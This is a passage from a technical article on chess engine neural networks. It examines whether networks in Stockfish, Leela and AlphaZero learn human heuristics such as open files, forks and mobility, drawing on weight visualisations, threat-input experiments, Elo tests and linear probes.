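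Two black bishops on g7 illustrate the difference. One faces a wall of White's pawns and the other has an open diagonal. The network without the board values both at 5.39 pawns, while the network with the board values the first at 4.53 and the second at 9.50. A player who cares about mobility would expect this. However, the second bishop is also helping an attack, and these values are the network's predictions rather than Stockfish's scores.

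Averaged over all the positions, the method gives odd values for the larger pieces:

| Source | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Smith, search of four half-moves | 1 | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 |
| Tang and colleagues | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The figure of five pawns understates a queen's value in Stockfish. Tang and colleagues suggest that the low figures arise because Stockfish ties its scores to the chance of winning. Once a player has lost a knight's worth of material, the game is often nearly lost, so further losses change the score less and less. Smith's values don't have this problem because they are the weights that go into the S-shaped curve, before it flattens large advantages.

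### A rook before and after its file opens

Removing pieces can also help to separate the effects of an edit. If White's a-pawn stood on d2 in the left-hand position from the worked example, it would close the rook's file. Moving it to e2 would open the file, but it would also repair White's pawn structure, because the pawn is isolated on d2 and has a neighbour on e2. For this example, the formula has its three earlier terms plus Shannon's penalty of 0.5 for a weak pawn.

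| Position | Score with the rook | Score without it | Rook's worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pawn on d2, file closed | −1.20 | −6.45 | 5.25 |
| Pawn on e2, file open | −0.30 | −5.95 | 5.65 |
| Pawn on e2, file open, White's knight moved to d2 | −0.45 | −5.95 | 5.50 |

Opening the file raises the score by 0.90, of which 0.40 is an increase in the rook's value and 0.50 is unrelated to the rook. The rook's 0.40 consists of an open-file bonus of 0.25 and 0.15 for extra mobility. In the last row, the knight is in the way, so the rook gets only the open-file bonus.

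The subtraction works because this formula is a sum. If the same scores first go through Spinnato's curve, the rook's worth rises by 6.6 percentage points, from 30.6 to 37.2. Without the weak-pawn penalty, it would rise by 3.6. So nearly half of the open file's apparent value comes from pawn structure, which no longer cancels because the curve is flatter when White is a rook down.

Spinnato, like Tang and colleagues, let Stockfish search each position, so their results measure the whole program rather than its network. In the first two positions, a search would find the knight fork on c7. Without the rook, Black's king can answer the check by moving to d7, where it guards the knight's way out of the corner. The rook's measured value would therefore include its part in the tactic. Moving the knight to d2 removes the fork, and the resulting change in evaluation would hide a difference of 0.15.

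The altered boards may also be unlike anything the network trained on. Removing a rook or queen may make Stockfish switch to its second network, which it uses for easily decided positions. Moving a pawn in front of the king would also change the king's shelter.

A less drastic control moves the rook to b1 instead of removing it, then makes the same pawn move. In the four-term formula, moving the pawn from d2 to e2 gains 0.50 with the rook on b1 and 0.90 with it on d1. The difference is again 0.40, but because neither side has lost a rook, the scores stay in a range where the curve is less of a problem. An experimenter would score the positions without search and repeat the comparison across many positions, because the rook may also be useful on b1.

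## Patterns visible in the weights

Every first-layer weight in an evaluation network corresponds to a piece on a particular square, so researchers can draw the weights on a chessboard and look for patterns along files, diagonals and knight's moves. This method requires no test positions, and search can't affect its results as it affected those of the piece-removal experiments.

### Drawing a neuron

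In a network with plain piece-square inputs, each first-layer neuron has 64 weights for white bishops, one per square. Colouring each square by its weight gives an 8 by 8 picture. The other eleven piece types, counting white and black separately, each give the neuron another picture.

Some of the neurons built earlier would be easy to recognise this way. The open-file neuron would have a bright d-file in its picture for white rooks and a dark d-file in both pawn pictures. The neuron for royal forks by a knight on e6 would have one bright square in its knight picture and the following ring in its picture for Black's queen. A + marks a weight of +1 and a dot marks 0.

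```
8  . . . + . + . .
7  . . + . . . + .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . + . . . + .
4  . . . + . + . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

One picture is rarely enough to tell what a neuron detects. The ring suggests a fork only if the knight picture is bright on e6 and the picture for Black's king has the same ring. A bright diagonal in a bishop picture means that a white bishop has much the same effect on the neuron anywhere along that diagonal. The diagonal may point at the enemy king, but the bishop weights stay the same when a pawn blocks the way, so any evidence that the neuron responds to blocked lines has to come from the pictures for other pieces.

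Stockfish's networks have many more pictures because their inputs pair each piece with a king square. In the early version that cp4space describes, each neuron has one picture for every combination of 64 king squares and 10 kinds of piece. That makes 640 pictures per neuron and 163,840 across the 256 neurons. In August 2021 the developers began mirroring the board so that the king always stands on files e to h, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021). This halved the first layer, but the networks have grown since. With 32 king squares, 11 kinds of piece (the later inputs include kings) and 3,072 neurons, there are over a million pictures.

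Many of these pictures may be near-copies because of how training works. Stockfish's *Features*, a documentation page for the training program, describes extra "virtual" inputs that exist only during training. One of these might stand for a white bishop on c4 wherever the king is. Suppose its weight settles at 0.30, and the separate weights for that bishop with the king on g1 and on c1 settle at 0.05 and −0.10. When the program writes the finished network, it adds the shared weight to each separate weight, giving 0.35 and 0.20. If the king rarely stands on some square in the training data, the separate weights for that square barely change from their random starting values. The picture for that square is then the shared picture plus those values. The network may therefore have learned a diagonal only once even if it appears in all 32 pictures.

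In the August 2024 TalkChess thread *Visualization of a NNUE*, a programmer called Shawn (Shawn Xu, according to another member) published drawings of a network with 1,024 first-layer neurons. Shawn started with one picture per neuron for white bishops, then added pawns, knights, rooks and queens. A later set put all the bishop pictures on the same colour scale so that viewers could compare neurons with large and small weights.

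Shawn had also tried drawing the weights for individual positions, but removed the option because the results were "underwhelming". Two examples followed anyway, both for Kiwipete, a crowded position that programmers use to test move generation. Another member asked whether "underwhelming" meant that the patterns didn't correspond to anything in the position, but no one in the thread answered.

Nobody in the thread counted how often NNUE weights form files, diagonals or knight patterns, and there seems to be no systematic measurement elsewhere, so it is unclear whether these shapes are common. The tools for counting them have existed for years. For example, ddobbelaere (2020) shared in *Analyze Stockfish NNUE weights* a script that loads Stockfish's first-layer weights.

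### From a neuron to the score

A piece on a bright square raises the neuron's sum. Whether it also raises the score depends on the later weights. If the first layer feeds the output directly, a neuron with a negative output weight lowers the score when active. Shawn published one set of bishop pictures with the values flipped for all such neurons, so that blue squares favour the side to move.

Even then, a neuron can have several output weights. The chess program Renegade uses a network whose 1,600 first-layer neurons feed directly into eight alternative outputs. The program computes the neurons once from each player's point of view, so each neuron has 16 output weights, which can differ in sign. Renegade's developers note that search uncovers tactics and that the network works best in positions without winning captures, so there is no obvious reason to expect forks in its weights.

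In Stockfish, two small layers lie between the first layer and the score, and they can reverse a first-layer neuron's effect from one position to another. A bright square in that neuron's weights can therefore be good in one position and bad in another. Suppose the neuron's output a feeds two neurons in the next layer, B = max(0, a − 3) and C = max(0, 5 − a), and the score is 2B + C. Raising a from 1 to 2 lowers the score from 4 to 3, but raising it from 6 to 7 raises the score from 6 to 8.

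A piece on a bright square may also have no effect. According to cp4space, the early Stockfish network limits each first-layer output to the range from 0 to 127. The piece therefore changes nothing if the neuron is already at the top of that range, or if its sum is so far below zero that one more piece can't make it positive.

### The piece-square path

One part of Stockfish's network avoids these problems. In May 2021 the developers introduced a new design, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606* (2021) lists with a gain of about 22 Elo in fast games. Among other changes, it gave each input a direct route to the score. An input such as "my knight on d5, my king on g1" has eight numbers that skip the neurons altogether. The program uses one of the eight, depending on how many pieces remain on the board, and adds up the numbers for all the pieces:

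score = ½ × (sum from the mover's point of view − sum from the opponent's) + output of the later layers

For example, if the mover's knight has +400 in the mover's sum and −380 in the opponent's, it contributes ½ × (400 + 380) = 390. Other pieces affect this figure only because the kings' squares and the number of pieces determine which entries the program uses. The 64 numbers for a knight therefore form a table much like the square weights that Smith's program learned, and a knight on a bright square raises the score by a known amount.

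Since June 2021, Stockfish's "eval" command has printed the two parts of the score separately, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021). The command also estimates each piece's value by removing the piece, as Tang and colleagues do, but without their search.

The direct path seems to have been most useful for material. When the Stockfish developers announced version 14, they said the new architecture handled large material imbalances better. For a short time, the program evaluated some positions using only the piece-square sum, skipping the rest of the network to save time. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210526-2321* (2021) records the end of this shortcut. The developers' tests suggested that better evaluation would make up for the lost speed.

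However, the table can't contain most of these heuristics. Like Smith's square weights, it doesn't reflect whether a rook's file is open.

The table doesn't give the whole value of a piece. If training lowered every knight's value in the table by 50 units and the later layers added 50 back for each knight, the scores would stay the same. A match with textbook piece values wouldn't count as rediscovery either, because Stockfish's training program fills the table with preset values before training begins.

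A poster in another TalkChess thread, *Neural nets, nodes to features?*, avoided the division between table and layers by ignoring the weights. The poster used linear regression to fit piece values to the scores of many NNUE programs, separately for eight phases of the game. These values include everything that affects the score, but they can't show which part of the network is responsible. The poster wanted to find programs with similar training data, on the theory that their piece values would change in similar ways over the course of a game.

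### Move patterns in Chessformer

Chessformer, the transformer design that Leela now uses, has a component that produces board-shaped patterns directly. An attention head computes a score for every pair of squares i and j, which determines how much information square i draws from square j:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d + G(i, j)

The first part, dot-product attention, multiplies two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adds the results. One list comes from the contents of square i and the other from the contents of square j. The second part, which Monroe and colleagues call Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), depends on the whole board. The network compresses the board into a short list of numbers and uses them to mix a set of templates, each with one number for every pair of squares. The largest Leela network in their study has 256 templates and Maia-3 has 128, and all the heads in a network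 share them.

For a fixed square i, the 64 values of G can be drawn as a picture of the board. Only the templates are weights. The mixture of templates changes with the position, so each picture is specific to one head, square and position.

The head then exponentiates the scores to turn them into proportions. Adding 2 to a square's score multiplies its share, relative to the other squares, by about 7. If both parts of the score add 2, the share is multiplied by about 55. The pinned knight in the earlier example stands out because it scores high on both parts.

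Monroe and colleagues ran Maia-3 on 30,000 positions from online blitz games to see what each of the two parts contributes. They first compared the pictures for the same head and square in different positions, then the pictures for different squares within the same position.

| Average correlation | GAB | Dot-product attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
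| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

GAB depends mostly on which square is receiving the information, and much less on the position. Dot-product attention is nearly the reverse, and tends to favour the same source squares whichever square is receiving. Monroe and colleagues take this as a sign that GAB mainly captures geometry specific to each square. The correlations support the "specific to each square" part, but they don't show that the geometry is related to chess moves. GAB would score 1 in the top row and about 0 in the bottom one even if each square had its own fixed random pattern.

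The evidence for chess-like shapes is a few pictures. Besides the rook-like one, Monroe and colleagues describe a head in Leela's network where GAB covers a wide range of piece moves early in the game but concentrates on king moves late in the game. This would make sense to a chess player, because kings become active once most of the other pieces are gone. The paper's appendix has more pictures, but no names for their shapes and no count of the heads with a rook's, bishop's or knight's pattern.

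Monroe and colleagues also trained small networks with simpler ways of representing position. One adds a learned list of numbers to each square. Another gives each head a fixed 15 by 15 table with one number for each possible displacement, such as "two up and one to the right". A knight's possible moves correspond to eight entries in that table. In networks trained on Leela's games, the table added 40 Elo over the simplest method and GAB added 83, although the GAB network was about 9% larger. In networks trained to predict human moves, the table made almost no difference (54.6% accuracy against 54.7%), while GAB reached 55.4%.

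The fixed table can already express how the pieces move, so GAB's extra gain probably comes from something else, perhaps from adapting to the position or treating the edge of the board differently. The results for human moves also suggest that a network can learn move geometry elsewhere, so a network without knight-shaped pictures could still have learned how knights move.

Even a perfect rook-shaped pattern in the weights isn't a heuristic, because it only reflects which squares are a rook's move apart. The rules determine this, and a network that predicts moves well has to learn it from its training games. The advice to put rooks on open files is a judgement about which positions are good. To follow it, the network would also have to check the file for pawns, then raise the score when a rook is on an open file or favour moves that put one there. A knight-shaped pattern could carry information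 between a knight's square and its targets, but an ablation is needed to show whether the network uses the pattern to find forks.

Stockfish's piece-square table has the opposite limitation. It gives values to squares but contains nothing about how the pieces move.

### Choosing among thousands of pictures

With this many pictures, some will look like chess patterns by chance. Suppose all the first-layer weights in the early Stockfish network were independent random numbers from a bell curve. Comparing each of the 163,840 pictures with the knight patterns around all 64 squares would take about 10.5 million comparisons. Well over a hundred would have a correlation above 0.5, and the best would probably be around 0.6. Publishing only the top ten would make it seem that this untrained network contained knight detectors.

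Attention heads have the same problem. Monroe and colleagues' large Leela network has 15 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 30,720 GAB pictures for every position.

A fair test would score every picture by the same rule. For files, one could measure how much of the variation in a picture is between files rather than within them:

file share = 8 × Σ (file average − overall average)² / Σ (weight − overall average)²

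The first sum runs over the eight files and the second over the 64 squares. A picture made of uniform columns scores 1. Shuffling the 64 weights at random gives an average score of 7/63, or 11%, whatever the weights are. The same calculation for the 15 diagonals in one direction gives 14/63, or 22%. A network with neither file nor diagonal structure could therefore seem to have twice as much diagonal structure as file structure.

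Shuffling isn't a strict enough control. A knight does similar jobs on d4 and e4, so neighbouring squares probably have similar weights, and any smooth picture would score higher than its shuffled version. Comparing different pieces in the same network would be more informative. If the weights reflect how pieces move, diagonals should be stronger in bishop pictures than in rook pictures, and files should be weaker.

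The test should also use networks trained from different random starting weights. The order of neurons is arbitrary, so neuron 17 in one network needn't correspond to neuron 17 in another. An experimenter could compare the whole distribution of scores, or match each neuron with its closest counterpart. The closest matches would show some resemblance even between random networks, so this method would need its own control.

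If people judge the pictures by eye, the experimenter should mix real and shuffled ones without telling them which is which, or at least decide in advance which pictures to show. Monroe and colleagues made their selection in advance for another part of their study. They listed the features they extracted from each of two layers of Maia-3 in an arbitrary order, labelled the first 20 from each layer, and reported the ones they couldn't interpret. They present the attention pictures only as examples.

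### Layers whose weights give exact interactions

In an ordinary network, the nonlinear functions make it hard to trace how the weights combine. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a type of layer that avoids this. Where an ordinary neuron outputs max(0, w·x), a bilinear one multiplies two weighted sums of the same inputs:

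(w·x)(v·x) = Σ_i Σ_j w_i v_j x_i x_j

With piece-square inputs, x_i x_j is 1 if both pieces are on their squares and 0 otherwise. The layer therefore adds an amount for each piece and each pair of pieces, and this description is exact for every position.

A bilinear neuron could approximate the open-file rule as R × (1 − P), where R is the number of white rooks on the d-file and P is the number of pawns there. This expands to R − RP, so each rook adds 1 and each pairing of a rook with a pawn on the file subtracts 1. Both terms would be visible in the weights. Two rooks and one pawn score 0, which avoids the earlier false positive. But one rook and two pawns score −1, a penalty that isn't in the human rule.

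The full list is long. With 768 piece-square inputs, there are 295,296 different amounts for each output. Pearce and colleagues condense it by arranging the amounts in a symmetric matrix Q and breaking the matrix into eigenvectors, u_1, u_2 and so on, each with its own strength λ:

output = λ_1 (u_1·x)² + λ_2 (u_2·x)² + …

In chess, each eigenvector would give one picture for each kind of piece. The eigenvector's overall sign has no meaning, because squaring removes it. The sign of λ shows whether a match with the pattern raises or lowers the layer's output. Pieces on squares with positive weights and pieces on squares with negative weights cancel out if both are present.

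Pearce and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and language models, not chess. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the strongest eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digits, and a handful of them preserved almost all of its accuracy. They also compared networks from separate training runs, a kind of check that the chess pictures lack. The top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. But the pictures were clear only with the right training. Without random noise added to the training images, the eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels at the edges.

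Some chess programs already have something similar. GaiaChess uses an NNUE that limits its first-layer outputs to a fixed range, multiplies them in pairs, and passes the results through ordinary layers. The pairwise list is exact only while both outputs in a pair are within that range.

Forks would be a good test for a fully bilinear chess network. A royal fork involves three pieces, but king-paired inputs reduce it to one pair, a white knight and a black queen, each combined with the square of Black's king. If the layer fed the score directly, a researcher could look up how much the pair adds to the score in each of the 1,672 placements where the knight attacks both king and queen. Comparing these amounts with those for placements where the knight attacks only one of the two would show whether the network adds a bonus for forks, without anyone having to choose a picture of the weights to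 interpret.

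## Engines that are given attack information as input

Chess programmers can also add a relation between pieces to a network's inputs and test whether the program gets stronger. If it does, the network was probably either missing some useful information about that relation or using considerable computation to work it out.

Attack inputs contain no new information, because the placement of the pieces determines every attack on the board. In *NNUE incomplete?*, a TalkChess thread from March 2026, Bas asked whether the lack of attack inputs weakens networks, and another member replied that a network could infer the attacks. But in a small network, this would take up neurons that might be more useful for something else. Stockfish's developers had begun supplying the attacks directly a few months before the thread.

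### Threat inputs

The code change of November 2025, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) reproduces, kept the king-paired piece-square inputs and added threat inputs. Each one stands for a piece p on square s and a piece q on square t:

T(p, s, q, t) = 1 if p is on s, q is on t and p attacks t; otherwise 0

The pieces can be the same colour, so the inputs cover defended pieces as well as threatened ones. The developers call their definition "extremely simplified" and use only a subset of the possible pairs, so the program's list may differ in places from the one below.

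```
8  r . . . r . k .
7  . . N . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . P P P
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

| Attacker | Attacked or defended piece | Active inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White knight c7 | Black rook a8 | 1 |
| White knight c7 | Black rook e8 | 1 |
| White king g1 | White pawns f2, g2, h2 | 3 |
| Black rook a8 | Black rook e8 | 1 |
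| Black rook e8 | Black rook a8, black king g8 | 2 |
| Black king g8 | Black pawns f7, g7, h7 | 3 |

The fork is represented by the two inputs in which the knight on c7 is the attacker. If White has only one knight, a single neuron can detect every fork of two rooks by that knight, wherever it stands. The neuron has a weight of +1 for every input in which a white knight attacks a black rook, and a constant of −1. The earlier scheme for royal forks, which used plain piece-square inputs, needed 64 neurons. If White has two knights, the single neuron can give a false positive, because two knights attacking one rook each also add up to 2.

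Threat inputs help even more with mobility, which is hard for one layer to compute because pieces block each other's lines. For a rook on a1, let r be the rook's own input and let T_k be 1 if the rook attacks a piece on a_k. Only the nearest piece on the file can make one of these inputs active, so the number of squares the rook attacks up the file is

N = 7r − Σ (k = 2 to 8) (8 − k) T_k

If the nearest piece is on a4, the rook attacks 7 − 4 = 3 squares. This count is a weighted sum of the inputs, which was impossible with piece-square inputs. One neuron could add up the mobility of all White's rooks, apart from errors where the program leaves out a pair. Finding mobility in a recent Stockfish network would therefore be weak evidence of rediscovery, even though mobility itself is not an input.

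A threat input records only the attack, without a value, so it isn't a heuristic. The value is learned in training. By contrast, Stockfish 12's hand-written rule for a knight attacking a rook included a bonus.

A poster in the *NNUE incomplete?* thread proposed inputs closer to the old rules, with separate ones for rooks on open, half-open and closed files, but had not yet tried them. People would choose these categories, but training would still set their values.

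### What the matches measured

The developers tested the new version against the old one at three speeds. The Elo figures below follow from the results.

| Thinking time | Games | Won | Lost | Approximate gain in Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 63,424 | 16,956 | 16,591 | 2.0 |
| Long | 27,876 | 7,417 | 7,110 | 3.8 |
| Very long | 12,458 | 3,353 | 3,102 | 7.0 |

The true gains may be a little smaller, because the developers stop such tests once the evidence is strong enough. The new version also had a newly trained network and minor changes to how the program rounds its weights, so the matches don't isolate the effect of the inputs.

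They measure speed as well as knowledge. In the TalkChess thread about the change, Stefan Pohl, who tests chess programs, put the loss of speed at 20–25% compared with a network of the same size without threat inputs. He added that the slowdown had previously made Stockfish weaker in fast games. This may explain why the gain grows with thinking time. Another member pointed out that the new version should play better than the old one when both search the same number of positions, but that it needs enough time to make up for its slower search.

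The gain also depends on the hardware. On ARM processors, which most phones use, the developers estimated a gain of 13.9 Elo at the long thinking time. The network is the same on any processor, so the larger gain on ARM presumably comes from running it more efficiently.

Later changes made Stockfish stronger without giving it new knowledge. In December 2025 the developers sped up the code that updates the threat inputs. The faster version won 8,026 of 30,240 games and lost 7,726, a gain of about 3.4 Elo (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251201-1626*, 2025). Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-0640* (2026) records another speedup, worth about 4.6 Elo in its test. These gains are similar to the 3.8 Elo from threat inputs in the long test, though the conditions may have differed. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) reports that a network trained with a different optimizer,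 the procedure that adjusts the weights, was slightly slower but evaluated positions better.

A lack of improvement would be just as hard to interpret. Munn (2026), in *Threat inputs and engine eval stability*, quotes sscg13, who wrote the Stockfish change, as saying that threat inputs slow the engine by a fixed amount and so are worthwhile only in large networks. A small network might therefore play worse with them even if it had never learned to recognise attacks. Matches in which both versions search the same number of positions would remove this problem.

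Stockfish 18 was the first release with threat inputs. Its developers announced a gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17, but this covers the whole release, which also included search improvements, faster code and a new training process that could handle more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela.

### Which inputs the developers kept

In February 2026 the developers removed the inputs for attacks on kings, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). This saved 13 MB, with no meaningful loss of strength in tests. The king-paired inputs already contain the same information for a knight, since "white knight on c7, black king on e8" always means check, but not for a rook, because another piece may be in the way. However, Stockfish 12's hand-written evaluation never scored positions with a king in check, and if the same is true of the network, an input for an attack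 on the enemy king is never active when the network scores a position.

In April the developers added inputs for a pawn with another pawn directly in front of it. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026) reports results that work out to gains of about 2.5 Elo in fast games and 1.4 in slower ones. Neither pawn attacks the other, since pawns capture diagonally. The relation is also easy to compute from piece-square inputs, because a white pawn can face a black one from only 40 squares and one neuron can detect each case. If the gains came from the new inputs, a network can benefit from receiving a relation directly even when the relation is easy to compute.

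Another change that month involved the inputs for attacks by pawns on the first and eighth ranks, where pawns can never stand. Training had left the weights for these attacks at random values, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260409-1953* (2026). Anyone drawing the new weights could mistake these values for learned ones. A bug in the handling of promotions also sometimes left one of these inputs active.

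Stockfish 19 removed redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. It also dropped the second network, which had evaluated easily decided positions. The announced gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18 is again for the whole release, including changes to training. The announcement doesn't list the redundant inputs or give a separate figure for the pawn pairs.

### More accurate networks that played worse

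Lombardo (2024), in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*, measured accuracy separately from playing strength. Lombardo wrote a chess program with a small NNUE that had 768 plain piece-square inputs, a first layer of 512 neurons and a second of 32. Lombardo trained the network to predict precomputed scores and measured its error on positions held back from training. Lombardo then trained new networks with additional inputs and had them play at 100 milliseconds per move.

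| Inputs added to piece placement | Error | Extra input changes per move | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.003134 | 0 | 0 |
| Each piece type present on each rank, file and diagonal | 0.003067 | 4.7 | −59 |
| Pairs of neighbouring pieces on a file | 0.002946 | 1.4 | −8 |
| Number of moves for each piece type | 0.003032 | 3.8 | −281 |
| Squares each piece type can move to | 0.002824 | 10.0 | −261 |

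Mobility inputs, which show the squares that pieces can move to, reduced the network's error by 10%, and the improvement held across repeated training runs. The four networks with these inputs had errors between 0.002809 and 0.002828, and the four without them had errors between 0.003121 and 0.003147. But the program lost 261 Elo with the added inputs, which Lombardo attributes to the computation needed to update them. Piece placement alone requires only 1.6 input changes per move.

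Lombardo chose the rank, file and diagonal inputs after drawing first-layer weights and finding that most neurons had patterns related to how the pieces move. Lombardo supports this impression with a few pictures but no count. These inputs reduced the error by only 2%, which makes sense, because a first-layer neuron can get nearly the same information by giving equal weights to all the squares on a line. Mobility is harder to compute, so there was more to gain from supplying it.

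The original network may already have computed a rough measure of mobility, and the extra inputs also added weights to train, so the lower error doesn't show that the network lacked this information. Lombardo had earlier tried a plain network with 1,024 first-layer neurons instead of 512, and its error was 0.00268, lower than with any of the added inputs. Extra neurons can reduce the error at least as much as mobility inputs can, although nobody checked whether the wider network used them to compute mobility.

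### Kernels shaped like piece moves

Before Leela adopted Chessformer, it used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer updates every square from nearby squares, using the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. Leela's standard kernel covers a 3 by 3 block. Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave, in *Optimized Kernels in MobileNet Architectures for Computer Chess*, replaced it with kernels shaped like the moves of knights (N), rooks (R) and bishops (B). Each covers the central square and eight others:

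```
B N R N B
N B R B N
R R * R R
N B R B N
B N R N B
```

These kernels give the network less attack information than threat inputs do. A rook kernel combines the squares in its pattern regardless of which piece is in the centre, and it includes squares behind a blocker. It covers only two squares in each direction, so the network needs several layers to cover a whole file.

Mathiot and colleagues trained small networks on games Leela had played against itself, training each design once. They compared residual blocks with MobileNet blocks. A residual block mixes all the network's channels (sets of 64 numbers, one per square) whenever it applies its kernels. A MobileNet block applies a separate kernel to each channel and mixes the channels in other steps. As a control, some networks had kernels with eight randomly chosen squares around the centre. In each size class, every network played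 3,000 games, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| Block and kernel | 6 blocks, 96 channels | 6 blocks, 192 channels | 18 blocks, 96 channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNet, knight, rook and bishop | 1,884.5 | 1,842 | 1,856.5 |
| MobileNet, full 5 by 5 | 1,682.5 | 1,419 | 1,235 |
| MobileNet, random | 1,599 | 1,057.5 | 1,544.5 |
| MobileNet, standard 3 by 3 | 1,215.5 | 1,169.5 | 1,673 |
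| Residual, knight, rook and bishop | 1,000 | 1,277.5 | 1,034.5 |
| Residual, random | 835.5 | 1,359 | 1,058.5 |
| Residual, standard 3 by 3 | 1,422.5 | 1,671.5 | 1,507.5 |

In MobileNet blocks, the chess-shaped kernels beat random ones that had the same number of weights and ran at the same speed. They also beat the full 5 by 5 kernel, which ran at almost the same speed and could have reproduced any of the chess shapes if training had set 16 of its 25 weights to zero. Their advantage over the full kernel therefore can't come from extra information or speed. Unless it was luck, since each network was trained only once, the chess shapes must have made the network easier to train.

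Mathiot and colleagues also measured the effect of speed alone by rewriting the code for the chess-shaped kernels so that the same trained networks ran about 1.5 times as fast. This raised the networks' estimated ratings by 49, 80 and 83 Elo in the three size classes. Before the rewrite, the shaped kernels led the full 5 by 5 kernel by 64, 66 and 145 Elo.

In residual blocks, the knight, rook and bishop kernels did worse than the standard kernel in every size class and worse than random kernels in two of the three. The value of supplying a pattern therefore depends on the rest of the network's design, and may also depend on the amount of training. These networks trained on 800,000 games, whereas Leela's full-sized networks generally train on hundreds of millions, which may be enough to learn the same patterns without being given them.

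## Probing AlphaZero for human concepts

McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to search for human concepts in AlphaZero, which learned from self-play without attack inputs or chess-shaped kernels. They published the results as a preprint in 2021 and in PNAS in 2022.

The probed AlphaZero network has 20 residual blocks. Each block outputs 256 channels for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations per chess position. A block applies two 3 by 3 convolutions, so information spreads by at most two squares per block (one more convolution comes before the first block). A knight's targets are close enough for the first block to combine them, but checking a whole file for pawns takes several blocks.

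### How the probes work

A linear probe predicts a concept from a weighted sum of activations. McGrath and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. They took positions from 100,000 human games, removed duplicates and computed the value of each concept. They had 93 concepts from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more themselves.
2. They ran the positions through AlphaZero and recorded the activations after each block. They repeated this for many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.
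3. For each combination of concept, block and checkpoint, they fitted a new set of weights on up to 100,000 positions. AlphaZero's own weights stayed fixed.
4. They scored each probe on positions that had played no part in the fitting.

For a numerical concept such as mobility, the fitting step looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ (Σ |w_i| + |b|)

Here z is the list of activations for a position, c is the concept's true value there, and N is the number of positions. The first term is the average squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each weight and pushes most weights to exactly zero. Without a penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidental patterns in its training positions. The setting λ controls the penalty's strength. For yes-or-no concepts such as forks, the weighted sum first passes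 through the same S-shaped curve that Beal and Smith's program used.

The probe is deliberately simple. It can't multiply activations together, and no weighted sum of piece-square inputs can give a rook's mobility. If a probe predicts mobility much better from block 10 than from the raw input, the network has probably done the nonlinear computation by block 10.

The score for a numerical concept is

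r² = 1 − Σ (c − prediction)² / Σ (c − average c)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For example, if the mobility differences in three positions are −4, 1 and 9 and the probe predicts −1, 2 and 8, the squared errors add up to 11. Always guessing the average, 2, would give 86, so r² is 1 − 11/86, or 0.87. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, then doubled the accuracy and subtracted 1, so guessing also scores 0.

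"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" plots the scores for each concept as a surface over network depth and training time, called a what-when-where plot. Depth 0 is the raw input, and step 0 is a network with random weights. If a concept scores well at either, a probe can read it without the network having learned anything.

### What became readable, and when

In most of the plots, the score is low for the raw input and the untrained network, and stays low until about 32,000 of the million training steps. In later checkpoints, it rises steeply over the first blocks and levels off, usually by block 10.

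| Concept | During training | Across the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish 8's total score | Rises after 16,000 steps, levels off at 128,000 | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, from 64,000 steps on |
| Mobility and king safety | Sharp rise at about 32,000 steps | No figures given |
| Stockfish 8's threats term | Rises, then falls as AlphaZero gets stronger | Peaks in an early block, then drops |
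| Can capture the opponent's queen | High after training | Rises over the early blocks |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | High after training | Rises through the whole network |
| Stockfish 8's imbalance term | Falls in later blocks after 100,000 steps | Peaks in an early block, then drops |

The figure of 0.75 is surprisingly high, since Stockfish's total score combines all its terms and AlphaZero never received any of them. But AlphaZero may not represent every term, because a probe could predict the total well while missing a term that rarely changes it much.

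The evidence on open files and forks is thinner. Two of the added concepts concern open files: one is true if a side controls an open file with its rooks or queen, and the other if both sides have a rook or queen on the same open file. McGrath and colleagues treat the second as a simple, objective feature for which any errors probably reflect noise, missing information or the penalty. They define a knight fork as a knight attacking at least two pieces worth more than itself, as long as the knight isn't pinned to its king. The knight on c7 in the worked example meets this definition. They plot the scores for open files and forks but don't give the numbers.

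AlphaZero's weights aren't public, so other researchers can't rerun the study. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the method on Leela networks with the same 20-block design. They sampled 12 checkpoints and probed for nine concepts, including rooks of both colours on an open file, a mate threat and a capturable queen. Comparing the plots by eye, they report a "striking similarity" to AlphaZero's. Leela's checkpoints don't correspond exactly to AlphaZero's, but the similarity makes the findings less likely to be peculiar to one company's training run.

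The depth at which a concept appears in a network may depend on how soon it matters in the game. Lovering and colleagues found that in Hex, probes detect immediately winning patterns best in the final layers, and patterns that help only later in the game best in the middle layers. Consistent with this, mate threats in AlphaZero become easier to detect up to the end of the network.

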